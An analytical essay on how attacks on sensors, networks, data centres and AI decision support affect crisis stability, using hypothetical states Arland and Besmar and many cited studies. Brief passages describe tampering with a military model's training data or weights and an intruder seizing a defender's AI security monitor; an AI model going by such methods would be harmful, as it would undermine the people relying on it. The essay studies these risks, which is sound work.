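*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that many important American nuclear command posts cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so a coordinated attack could damage several at once. The bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado can withstand a considerable blast, but modern weapons that burrow into the ground before exploding have made it less secure.

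Flying command posts could take over if an attack disabled those on the ground. The crew of the E-6B, which now relays orders to submarines, can also send launch commands to land-based missiles in that case. Such an aircraft could restore some control in minutes even if the bunker never reopened. It needs an airbase, tankers and safe airspace, however, and Hays adds that long-range air defences increasingly threaten aircraft of this size. Besmar, with three or four headquarters and perhaps no flying one, could lose far more control to the same number of missiles.

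Schneider considers cables the most secure way to send orders within a country's own territory, because an attacker has to reach them physically. Undersea cables are much easier to reach. The experts Kunertova consulted put damage to undersea cables among the four most likely attacks on military AI, along with blinding sensors, feeding the software confusing information and spying on suppliers' laboratories. An attacker who cuts a cable can be confident that it has stopped carrying traffic, but whether anyone loses contact depends on how many other routes there are.

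Ukraine is the best recent evidence on attacks against a power supply. Russia has attacked its grid since October 2022 and, by Kaluderovic's account, has destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half the pre-war total. Millions of people have had rolling blackouts of up to four days. But the damage built up over more than three years, and Ukraine's army has gone on fighting, so the case is better evidence about a long war than about what Arland could do to Besmar's power supply in the first hour.

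### The data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Banking, payments and other services failed, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

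Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE caused structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to a company statement quoted in GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. After further strikes, it indicated on its status page that its two Gulf cloud regions would take months to restore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

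Cloud companies keep copies of their customers' work at several sites, on the assumption that a fire or flood will disable only one. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this protection failed because several sites were damaged at once. An attacker can choose to hit all the copies, so keeping several is less reliable protection against an attack than against accidents.

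The military effect of Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres is unknown. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the forces did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations. Iran hit the data centres after the United States had begun bombing Iran, so a second mover whose drones survive can also do this kind of damage. An attacker with a large cloud industry should count this among the risks of going first.

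### One exchange or forty-five links

Suppose Besmar has ten command posts that can talk to each other only through one central exchange. This network needs only ten links, is cheap and fast, and lets whoever runs the exchange control who receives which order. But one missile that hits the exchange would cut off contact between all ten posts, even though the posts themselves would be undamaged.

If every post instead has a direct link to every other, Besmar needs 45 links. Losing one post then leaves the other nine in full contact, and losing five leaves the other five in full contact.

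The difference also affects how confident Arland can be of success. If each missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, a single missile fired at the exchange has a 70 per cent chance of disabling the whole network. If the posts are linked directly, Arland would have to destroy at least nine of the ten to stop all communication between them. Firing one missile at each post would achieve this about 15 per cent of the time.

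That figure is valid only if the posts fail independently. If all ten run the same faulty software, one intrusion might disable them together, and the additional links would not help. Schneider gives a similar warning about weapons that share components or depend on a single navigation system.

Her article generalizes from this kind of comparison. Scholars disagree about whether cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely, and she thinks they have neglected the shape of the networks under attack. She draws on percolation theory, the study of how networks break down as they lose nodes or links. A dense network of small nodes with many paths (her example is the internet) can lose very many nodes at random and still function. A network with a few big hubs fails after far fewer losses. An attacker, though, would target the busiest nodes first, which does more damage than losing the same number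 at random.

States still have good reasons to build hubs. A hub lets them combine data quickly, and nuclear command in particular needs tight control over who can give an order. In Schneider's account, American forces now have so many sensors that losing one matters much less than it did when a few satellites supplied the warning. AI can help keep the picture usable when some sensors are lost, and software can discard a false reading that the others contradict. But the data flow into a few processing centres, and even fewer posts can order nuclear use. Schneider thinks a cyberattack on those posts would be the most dangerous kind and the least likely to succeed.

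She then describes how the shape of a network might affect three routes to nuclear use. In *deliberate* escalation, a government uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. *Inadvertent* escalation is an unplanned result of conventional fighting, for instance when an attack on a conventional target also threatens the victim's nuclear forces. *Accidental* use happens without anyone choosing it, perhaps because a crew misunderstands an order.

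| | A few large hubs with few paths | Many small nodes with many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks entangled | Inadvertent use is likelier here than in the other three cases | Accidental use is likelier here than in the other three cases |
| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | Deliberate use is likelier here than in the other three cases | Hardest for a cyberattack to disable, but also the costliest and slowest to run |

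An attacker facing separate networks with a few hubs knows which system it is hitting and can expect a large effect, so it may be tempted to follow with a nuclear first strike. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy has reason to attack them even in a limited war, and the victim may think its nuclear forces are the target. In a dense, entangled network, no single node is as valuable a target, but the network is so complicated that its operators may misread a fault when their forces are on alert.

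Separating entangled nuclear and conventional networks would, by Schneider's reasoning, reduce the danger of a misunderstanding but give an attacker a clearer nuclear target, unless the state also paid for many more nodes and paths. Her table presents hypotheses that she applies to real systems but does not test against cases of nuclear escalation. It also ranks the risks without measuring them, so deliberate use could be very unlikely even where she thinks it likeliest.

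Most of the table does not apply to two countries without nuclear weapons, but how much an opening attack achieves still depends on the shape of the network. If Besmar's network relies on one exchange, Besmar has more to lose by being struck first, so it needs less evidence of an attack before it strikes.

### What AI adds to the list of targets

Kunertova groups the things military AI depends on into computing power, data and algorithms. She argues that these dependencies do not create a fundamentally new kind of vulnerability. Attackers still hack, jam or bomb, but these attacks do more harm once commanders rely on the software to see what is happening and decide what to do.

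Computing power needs specialised chips, electricity and cooling, and an opponent can attack any of them. How much such an attack harms a force depends on where its software runs. Kaluderovic reports that by mid-2022 Ukraine had moved more than ten petabytes of data from ministries, universities, companies and individuals into Western clouds. This put the data beyond the reach of most Russian missiles but made Ukraine dependent on its links to those clouds. A high-definition video feed from a drone takes about 10 megabits per second and a Starlink terminal can send 10 to 30, so it can carry at most three feeds.

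Kaluderovic imagines a battle in which jammers cut 800 drones off from the cloud after 18 minutes. The drones keep flying but go on attacking positions that Russian guns have already left. She proposes putting servers with front-line units, at perhaps $5 million each including protection, power and cooling. Those servers, and small processors in the drones, would keep working without access to the cloud.

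Damage to data can be less obvious than a dead radar screen, because a model that receives bad data may go on naming targets as usual. An opponent can blind sensors, mislead them, or flood the software with things it has no category for. Kunertova adds that developers train most models on synthetic data or on earlier wars, which may fit the present one badly even before anyone interferes.

An intruder could also target the model itself by tampering with the examples it learns from or with its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This could happen months before a crisis. Engineers could reload a clean copy if they had one and knew when the tampering began. Kunertova warns that complex systems also fail on their own, so foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown.

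Her experts ranked people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, because attackers can deceive them and they lose skills they hand over to machines. Data and algorithms came next, and computing power last. Putting computing power last seems odd after drone strikes in the Gulf disabled large data centres for months, though it makes more sense for a force that runs its most important software on its own equipment or can move the work elsewhere. The ranking records the opinions of a small group and does not measure damage.

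### How good is the promise of two days?

A sceptic could tell Arland's president that attacks on command networks are uncertain, slow to prepare and often cause damage that can be repaired quickly. Schneider's article supports much of this. Planting flaws in the components of an opponent's weapons takes years. Disabling several kinds of sensor requires a separate way into each, and any of these may close before the crisis. She also cites studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys that found no link between cyberattacks and more violent crises. Those findings may not apply to a rare and much larger attack on nuclear command.

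A plan that needs several uncertain parts to succeed is less likely to work than any one of them. Suppose Arland needs its jamming, a strike on Besmar's headquarters and an intrusion all to succeed within the same hour, with chances of 90, 80 and 50 per cent respectively. If the three are independent, the whole plan has a 36 per cent chance of working. With the earlier losses of 40 and 160, and a failed strike again as bad as being struck first, Arland's threshold rises from 25 to 73 per cent.

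Quick repairs are less reassuring when an attacker needs only a brief disruption. In the example of the two fleets, the jamming had to last only while the missiles were arriving, and repairing the defences an hour later would not recover the ships Besmar had lost. Some attacks also do damage that takes a long time to repair, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf discovered.

Besmar does not know that Arland's plan has a 36 per cent chance of success. Schneider observes that uncertainty about one's own weaknesses can produce either complacency or anxiety. An anxious government in Besmar may assume that the attack would work, estimate its loss from being struck first at 160, and strike on much weaker evidence than it should.

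## What can the side that was hit still see, decide and order?

Suppose Arland attacks after all. At two in the morning, four of Besmar's six coastal radars stop reporting, the line to one headquarters goes dead, and an officer at another headquarters wakes the prime minister. Besmar's officers have to work out whether this is an attack, who is behind it, what they have left and whether more is coming. Then the prime minister has to choose a response, and somebody has to get the order to the ships. They do this in a *degraded decision environment*, the conditions a second mover decides in after it has lost sensors, links or command nodes, or no longer trusts them.

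### The first hour

Besmar's staff will notice within seconds if a radar stops working, but if an intruder feeds them last night's radar picture, they may not learn of the attack until missiles hit the harbour.

Once the side that was hit notices a fault, it must decide whether anybody caused it. *More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty 2021), a study of command in future wars, describes a fictional American officer in Latvia in 2030 whose four drones all malfunction at once. She could believe that one or two had broken down, but not four. Her reasoning is sound if drones fail independently. If each fails on one flight in 20, all four will fail together about once in 160,000 flights. But a bad software update might disable all four once in 1,000 flights, so she should suspect the enemy first only if jamming is more common than that, as it probably is near the Russian border.

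Ordinary faults have caused alarming failures before. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) describes how a faulty computer chip made American warning systems show incoming missiles in 1980. In 2010 a hardware failure cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, which is longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive. In a crisis, the president might have had to decide what to do before engineers could explain the failure.

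Naming the attacker can be just as slow. Radar can trace a missile back towards its launcher, but an intrusion into a computer network may leave no trail. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought that a faked warning of nuclear attack would most plausibly come from a third party, presumably because a nuclear power has little to gain by convincing its opponent that missiles are on the way. After a week of crisis, Besmar might be 90 per cent sure that Arland was responsible. If it retaliated, it would have a one in ten chance of attacking an innocent country. A telephone call might help, but Arland would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, and the attack may have cut the line.

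Besmar must also find out what it has left. Suppose it calls its ten ships and three answer. The other seven may be sunk, or intact but jammed, or keeping radio silence so that Arland cannot find them. In the earlier salvo example, ten ships could get five missiles past Arland's defences, but three ships could not get any through. The prime minister might therefore give up a fight that Besmar could still win, or order one that it can no longer win.

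Late information causes similar mistakes. If a report on Arland's fleet takes half an hour to arrive, a ship steaming at 30 knots may be 15 nautical miles from the reported position. A missile with its own seeker might still find the ship, but Besmar would have to search a much larger area.

The prime minister also has to judge whether a second attack is coming. Dennis Phua argues in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret what has happened. Besmar might send its ships to sea on suspicion alone. If Arland misread the move and fired its next salvo early, the attack would seem to confirm Besmar's suspicion.

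When a nuclear state chooses its response, it is partly choosing how long to wait. Hays describes three possibilities for the United States, which deliberately does not publish its preference. The president could launch when sensors clearly confirm a large attack, after the first warheads explode, or perhaps only when the whole attack is over. The first option, launch on warning, relies on sensors that the enemy may have blinded or deceived. Waiting for explosions removes any doubt that the attack is real, but the president may lose some of the weapons and command posts needed for a reply.

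The order still has to reach the forces. American nuclear orders are short encrypted messages sent over several radio and satellite routes at once. If four routes each had only a 30 per cent chance of working, and failed independently, the order would still get through 76 per cent of the time. Crews check the order against sealed codes, which should stop a forged order but also means that a crew should not obey a genuine order it cannot verify. An order to Besmar's fleet is harder to send, because it must include the positions of moving targets and goes out of date within the hour.

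### A dead screen and a false one

Besmar's officers may have no data, partial data or corrupted data, and each leads to different mistakes. Suppose that before they look at their last radar, they put the chance of a second attack at 50 per cent. When the radar works, it detects 90 per cent of real attacks, and when no attack is coming, it gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. The government will send its ships out of port if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent.

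| Condition of the radar | What the staff see | Chance of attack they believe in | Chance they would give if they knew the radar's condition | What the ships do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working and trusted | No missiles | 10% | 10% | Stay |
| Dead | Nothing | 50% | 50% | Leave |
| Covers half the approaches | No missiles | 36% | 36% | Leave |
| An intruder always shows an empty sky, and nobody suspects it | No missiles | 10% | 50% | Stay |
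| Working, but the staff fear that an intruder is reversing its picture | No missiles | 50% | 10% | Leave |

A government whose radar is dead knows that it lacks information, so it moves its ships out of port. A corrupted radar misleads it into leaving them there, even though the chance of an attack is 50 per cent. Partial data can mislead in the same way if the staff forget what is missing. If the radar covers only half the approaches, an empty screen should reassure them only a little.

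In the last row, the radar works properly, but the staff think there is an even chance that an intruder is reversing its picture, which makes its reading worthless to them. For a single radar, this is no worse than a failure. Distrust does more harm than a failure because it spreads, as Schneider warned. If one radar fails, Besmar can still believe the other five, but if engineers find malicious code in one and all six run the same software, the staff may stop believing any of them.

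Leaders who find such code during a crisis must also judge whether more attacks will follow and what the intruder wanted, as Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out. A false but credible claim to have planted code could shake their confidence in the same way, so a well-timed one from Arland might lead Besmar to stop using part of its command system.

Leaders who distrust their data also doubt good news. A report from Besmar's sensors that Arland's missiles are returning to their sheds could end the crisis, but only if the prime minister believes it. A back-up headquarters may not help, since it probably receives the same data.

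AI could make this worse by producing convincing fakes. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* quotes an American counter-intelligence official as saying that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect." The official was mostly concerned with cloned voices and invented identities. A forged video of a minister is a different problem from a corrupted radar feed, but the prime minister may receive both in the same hour.

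However, losing a communications link can be worse than having data that officers distrust. An officer who doubts a radar can telephone a lighthouse or send up an aircraft, but cannot send any order without a working link. Corrupted data does the most harm when Besmar has no independent way to check it, and an attacker who has destroyed four of the six radars has already removed some of the checks.

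### Decision support on bad data

AI decision support could help Besmar's officers through the first hour. Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would give more decision makers more time to confer. But the developers of Besmar's system may have built and tested it with all six radars working.

Recognition software learns from labelled examples and then gives each new object a score for every category in those examples. Suppose Besmar's software has only three categories, fishing boats, ferries and frigates, and Arland tows a barge fitted with metal reflectors into the strait. The software has to classify the barge as one of the three, and may score it 95 per cent as a frigate. That score mainly reflects how much more the barge resembles a frigate than a fishing boat or a ferry. Developers can add a test for unfamiliar objects, but they have to anticipate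 the need and make it work under jamming.

The software can also fail to give a warning. For example, a program might sound the alarm only when at least three radars detect a missile. With six radars it can tolerate three misses, but with only two left it can never sound the alarm, however many missiles are coming.

Besmar's engineers could lower the setting to one. If each radar gives a false reading on 5 per cent of quiet nights, independently of the others, the original system would sound a false alarm about once in 450 nights, and the reduced system about once in ten. After losing the radars, Besmar must therefore choose between software that misses every attack and software that often sounds false alarms, at the moment when they are most dangerous.

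Software that combines several sources can also make one error look like two pieces of evidence. Hays explains that American nuclear warning relies on independent types of sensor to limit false alarms. If two sensors each give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, they will be wrong together 1 per cent of the time. If both draw on the same corrupted feed, they will be wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and the display will still show two confirmations. Hays also asks how much weight to give data from the large new networks of cheaper satellites, which have not passed the strict tests that older nuclear warning satellites passed.

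The effect of a software error depends on the people using the software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns that officers tend to trust machines too much, especially under stress and when time is short. He says there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expects AI to influence nuclear decisions through the surrounding intelligence and conventional systems. An error in one program can pass into the next, and by the time the conclusion reaches a president, nobody in the room may know that AI helped produce it.

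Officers may also abandon the software too readily after a few visible mistakes. Suppose it identifies 95 of every 100 ships correctly in peacetime but only 60 under jamming. In the time it takes to process 100 ships, officers working by hand can identify only 20, with 90 per cent accuracy. The software therefore gives them 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, while manual work gives them 18 and two. The software may be more useful for deciding which harbours to evacuate, but riskier for deciding which ships to fire on, because its 40 errors could include many ferries mistaken for warships.

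These figures are invented. Shanahan makes arguments but gives no error rates, and he notes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Testing a ship classifier against jamming would measure part of the problem, but not whether a tired officer would notice that the classifier had gone wrong, or whether a minister would act on its answer before anyone noticed the error.

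### Attacks that look nuclear

When one nuclear power attacks another's sensors, the victim has to ask whether the attack is the start of a nuclear war. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) argue that attacks intended only to win a conventional war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons in three ways.

Attacks on early-warning systems during a conventional war could make a nuclear crisis less stable. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites, so the United States might strike the radars to protect them. Moscow would lose part of its nuclear warning and might think that an attack on its nuclear forces would come next. It could respond by dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or issuing nuclear threats, and Washington might take any of these as a sign that Russia was about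 to use nuclear weapons first. If the United States also attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing missiles so that it could launch them at very short notice.

Acton and colleagues think the United States has less reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, but attacks on its sensors could still cause escalation. China might disable American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences. Washington could wrongly conclude that China was preparing a nuclear strike, a mistake Acton and colleagues call *misinterpreted warning*.

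Even if Washington understood China's purpose, it might worry about what would happen if the war turned nuclear later. American strategy includes plans to limit damage by destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be fired, and finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors. If China was steadily destroying those sensors, American leaders might feel they had to act before the *damage-limitation window* closed. A Chinese assurance that the attacks were purely conventional would not remove this fear, even if Washington believed it.

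The more common attacks on satellites are in conventional war, the less one should raise suspicion of a coming nuclear strike. Suppose Washington puts the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 2 per cent, and thinks that an enemy planning one would nine times in ten attack the satellites first. If an enemy fighting a conventional war would attack them six times in ten, the attack raises the chance only to 3 per cent. If a conventional attacker would do so one time in ten, the chance rises to more than 15 per cent. A government that knows its opponent's conventional plans is therefore less likely to misread such an attack. But the attack also destroys sensors that could have shown whether missiles were on their way.

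In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expected technology to make "incidental attacks", in which a nuclear system is attacked because of its conventional role, more likely. Warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders. If the United States fielded conventional gliders, Russia's nuclear warning satellites would therefore gain a conventional role, giving American planners a reason to attack them. Acton also noted that cost-cutting after the Cold War had left the American system with fewer back-ups.

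Computer intrusions are especially easy to misread, because code that only collects intelligence can look like code meant to do damage. Russian analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought the isolated command systems of strategic forces were probably safe from cyberattack. They considered the radio channels to early-warning satellites more exposed, and feared that an intruder could use them to create a false warning.

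### Reasons to hold back

Critics of this argument accept that the attacks would be alarming but doubt that a leader would answer them with nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, say that the argument depends on *use-or-lose pressure*, the incentive to use a capability before an enemy can destroy or disable it. They call this a false dilemma because a state whose missiles are in danger can instead send submarines to sea, hide its mobile launchers, go on fighting with conventional weapons, negotiate or surrender. Firing nuclear weapons at a country that can retaliate would invite the destruction the state fears.

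In their view, damage may make the second mover more cautious. A government that has lost half its missiles and cannot predict the enemy's next move is in a weaker position, and may decide to stop the war. Kroenig and Massa add that sharing can even make a disarming strike harder, because the attacker has to destroy more targets.

They also doubt that the victim would have time to act. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 kilometres in six minutes, and in that time the defender would have to identify it, inform its leaders, decide and launch. This argument is persuasive for a single bomber, but less so for a campaign. If an enemy spent three days attacking a country's radars and launchers one by one, the government would have plenty of time to consider using the weapons it still had.

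The objection is strongest against the idea that a weak nuclear state would deliberately attack a strong one. It is weaker against the fear that the damage-limitation window might tempt the stronger side. Kroenig and Massa also concede that states protecting vulnerable forces may raise alert levels or hand launch authority to subordinates, which could plausibly increase the risk of an accident.

History gives the critics some support. Kroenig and Massa examined the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case in which weapons or systems with both nuclear and conventional roles had led to nuclear use. But none of these involved one nuclear power blinding another's warning satellites in a major war, so the most dangerous scenario remains untested.

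A second mover can also prepare to operate with reduced communications. Dougherty and his colleagues ran more than ten war games set around 2030, in which Chinese and Russian teams attacked American information and command systems. Jamming reduced communications but never cut them off entirely, because the radio spectrum is too broad to jam all at once. Russian teams lacked the submarines to quickly cut the many cables between Europe and North America. But attacks on the cables to Taiwan, Japan, Guam and Hawaii often severed their internet connections, leaving them to rely on satellites, which had less capacity.

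Even with their surviving links, the American teams often lost control of events and seemed unable to recover. Dougherty concluded that American forces should train to fight with damaged networks and let junior commanders act on their own judgement. His recommendation is evidence that such training would help, and that in 2021 he thought American forces were doing too little of it. The games depended on assumptions about weapons a decade away, so they are better evidence of how a force might fail than of how often it would.

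Retaliation may not need much information, since the locations of cities are already known. Britain's prime minister writes letters telling the captains of its nuclear submarines what to do if they lose all contact, and Hays notes that there is no public evidence of an American equivalent. A state that only needs to inflict terrible damage can do so after losing most of its sensors, provided that some weapons survive and it can tell who attacked, but a state that plans to destroy the enemy's mobile missiles needs those sensors to find them.

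The same reasoning applies less well to Besmar, which has no nuclear weapons. Besmar cannot hit Arland's fleet without knowing where the ships are, but it knows where Arland's ports, power stations and airfields are. If Arland's attack leaves it unable to find the ships, Besmar may fire its remaining missiles at those fixed targets instead. Arland's attack would then have caused a battle over a strait to spread to Arland's own territory.

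## Does AI favour the side that strikes first or the side that strikes second?

AI can help either side in the strait. Software that finds Besmar's ships faster makes Arland's opening attack more effective, while drones that fly without a radio link let Besmar keep fighting after that attack. The effect of such tools on crisis stability depends on how they change F, the loss a government expects if it strikes first, and S, the loss it expects if its opponent does. As before, a government attacks if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above F/S.

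For both countries F is 40 and S is 80, so the threshold is 0.5. Better targeting software in Arland might lower Arland's F to 30 and raise Besmar's S to 100. Arland's threshold then falls to 0.375 and Besmar's to 0.4, so Besmar is more willing to attack even though it has bought nothing. Drones that work without a link have the opposite effect. If Besmar buys them, then from the same starting values its S might fall to 60 and Arland's F might rise to 50. Besmar's threshold would rise to 0.67 and Arland's to about 0.63.

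Few of these tools help only one side.

| Use of AI | Side it probably helps more | How it can help the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying targets quickly | First striker | The second mover can find the attacker's ships for its reply |
| Timing many attacks together | First striker | The second mover can coordinate a reply from scattered units |
| Finding flaws in software | First striker | The defender can find and repair the same flaws |
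| Weapons that work without a link | Second mover | The attacker can send them through the defender's jamming |
| Rerouting messages around damage | Second mover | The attacker's own network survives the reply better |
| Analysing warning data | Second mover | The attacker can check whether its victim has gone on alert |
| Planning decoys and concealment | Second mover | The attacker can hide its preparations |

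The evidence on how these effects balance is thin, and RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists deep uncertainty about AI's impact among its main findings. But the arguments suggest that AI helps a first striker much more in a conventional war than in a nuclear one, because a conventional attacker can win by destroying most of its opponent's forces, while a nuclear attacker has to destroy very nearly all of them.

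### Most of the launchers, or all of them

Suppose Besmar has 20 lorries carrying anti-ship missiles, and each moves at random about once an hour. Arland's satellites photograph all 20, but its analysts need 90 minutes to find the lorries in the pictures and its missiles need another 10 to arrive. Each lorry has about a 19 per cent chance of not moving in those 100 minutes, so Arland would hit about four. If software finds the lorries in 5 minutes, the chance rises to 78 per cent and Arland would hit 15 or 16.

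That would probably win Arland the naval battle. If the lorries carried nuclear missiles, though, Arland would need to hit all 20, and the chance that none of them had moved is below 1 per cent. Even software that worked instantly would raise that chance to only about 4 per cent, because Arland's missiles would still take 10 minutes to arrive.

James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, has written about a case that falls between the two, in which a state attacks nuclear forces with conventional weapons. In War on the Rocks, he argued that machine learning could help aircraft and drones carry precision weapons through enemy defences, but added that AI might strengthen a state's ability to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020), he thought AI was unlikely to change the strategic balance on its own, and looked instead at what it might do in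 combination with drone swarms and hypersonic missiles.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argued more strongly that autonomous weapons would spread easily, were bound to cause an arms race, and would make crises less stable and escalation more likely. They reasoned from the Cold War and the remotely controlled drones of the day. Their article and Johnson's both predate current AI systems, so they are better evidence of how the danger might arise than of how large it is now.

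AI could also improve an attack that has several parts. Arland's plan to combine jamming, a missile strike and an intrusion had a 36 per cent chance of working. If AI found Arland's hackers more ways in and raised the intrusion's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, the plan's chance would rise to about 58 per cent. Arland's threshold would fall from 73 to 57 per cent, even though its missiles and jammers were no better.

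Besmar's engineers could use AI too. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) considers whether AI favours cyber attack or cyber defence. An intruder today needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, AI could help the defender more by writing software with fewer flaws. But an intruder who took over the defender's AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. Armed forces also run a lot of old software, so Besmar might have to wait years for the benefit, while Arland could search the old code for flaws now.

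The RAND report also compares a few excellent weapons with many cheap ones, using the example of 300 autonomous fighters against 950 simpler drones. The fighters can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every fighter lost. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The drones win because their strength is 950², or 902,500, while the fighters' is 9 × 300², or 810,000.

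The same arithmetic makes surprise valuable. If an opening attack destroyed 60 of the drones on the ground, the remaining 890 would score 792,100 and the fighters would win. Cheap drones therefore help the side that strikes second only if it scatters them. Parking them in rows at three airfields would give the other side a better reason to strike first.

### The price of a disarming strike

Destroying most of an opponent's nuclear launchers is not enough for a disarming strike, but an attacker might be able to deal with the rest by spending more. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could make this affordable for one country but not for its rival. He writes that the attacker must stop its opponent from launching on warning, destroy the silos, find and destroy the submarines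 and mobile launchers, and intercept whatever survives. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He thinks the technical tasks are physically possible but have always cost too much to do on the necessary scale.

Pimpale's measure is the *cost-exchange ratio*, or how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon that the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million, the side building missiles wins the race when an interceptor costs $10 million, and the side building interceptors wins when one costs $100,000. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and administration behind military hardware, cutting its cost by a factor of ten, and a country with a large lead in AI would get that saving while its rival would not.

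A tenfold saving would not be enough in Pimpale's own example, because it would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile. In the company accounts he cites, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending at two American rocket firms. Removing them entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

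Pimpale expects production to become cheaper because its cost includes engineers' time and components whose price mostly reflects design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A large saving is plausible, but the tenfold figure is a forecast.

American missile defences currently fall far short of reliably stopping the missiles that would survive a first strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale assumes the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If 11 missiles survived an American first strike and the defence fired four interceptors at each, it would use all 44 and have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping every missile, assuming the interceptors fail independently. Pimpale imagines adding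 thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

The longer version also limits how far the argument applies to a crisis. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and have only a few submarines at sea. In a crisis, they would send the launchers out and put more submarines on patrol. An attack on an unsuspecting country would be preventive rather than preemptive. During a crisis, the same capability would be most useful in the first hours, before the other side had dispersed its forces and when diplomats had had the least time to work.

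### Finding every submarine

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the broader possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines can no longer hide, and of AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher. Pimpale describes how satellites might help find submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Both methods would reveal a submarine only briefly, so he thinks an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow it.

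Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that using AI to find submarines would work (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, interview recorded in November 2025). Winter-Levy accepts that AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals that people would miss. But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and shipping is making the sea noisier while submarines are built to be quiet. A defender can also make the search harder by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

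The attacker must also find all the submarines at once. If it had a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, it would sink all ten only 60 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz adds that underwater drones are too small to carry much power and cannot easily communicate while submerged. He takes the threat to submarines seriously where geography helps the searcher. For example, sensors laid in advance across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could reveal when a submarine passed through. But he thinks watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known channels, would take a very large number of sensors and better batteries and electronics, as well as better AI.

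Mobile missile launchers are easier targets. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding them, because the task is to recognise a pattern in more images than analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can collect pictures to train the software. He expects AI could cut the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. Horowitz replies that after locating a launcher, the attacker must still pass its position to a weapon, which must arrive before the launcher leaves.

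Hiding launchers can be cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and moving at night or under cloud. If Besmar had 20 launchers and 80 decoys that Arland's software could not tell apart, Arland would need 100 missiles instead of 20. Winter-Levy also suggests making launchers drive faster. In open country, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 707 square kilometres.

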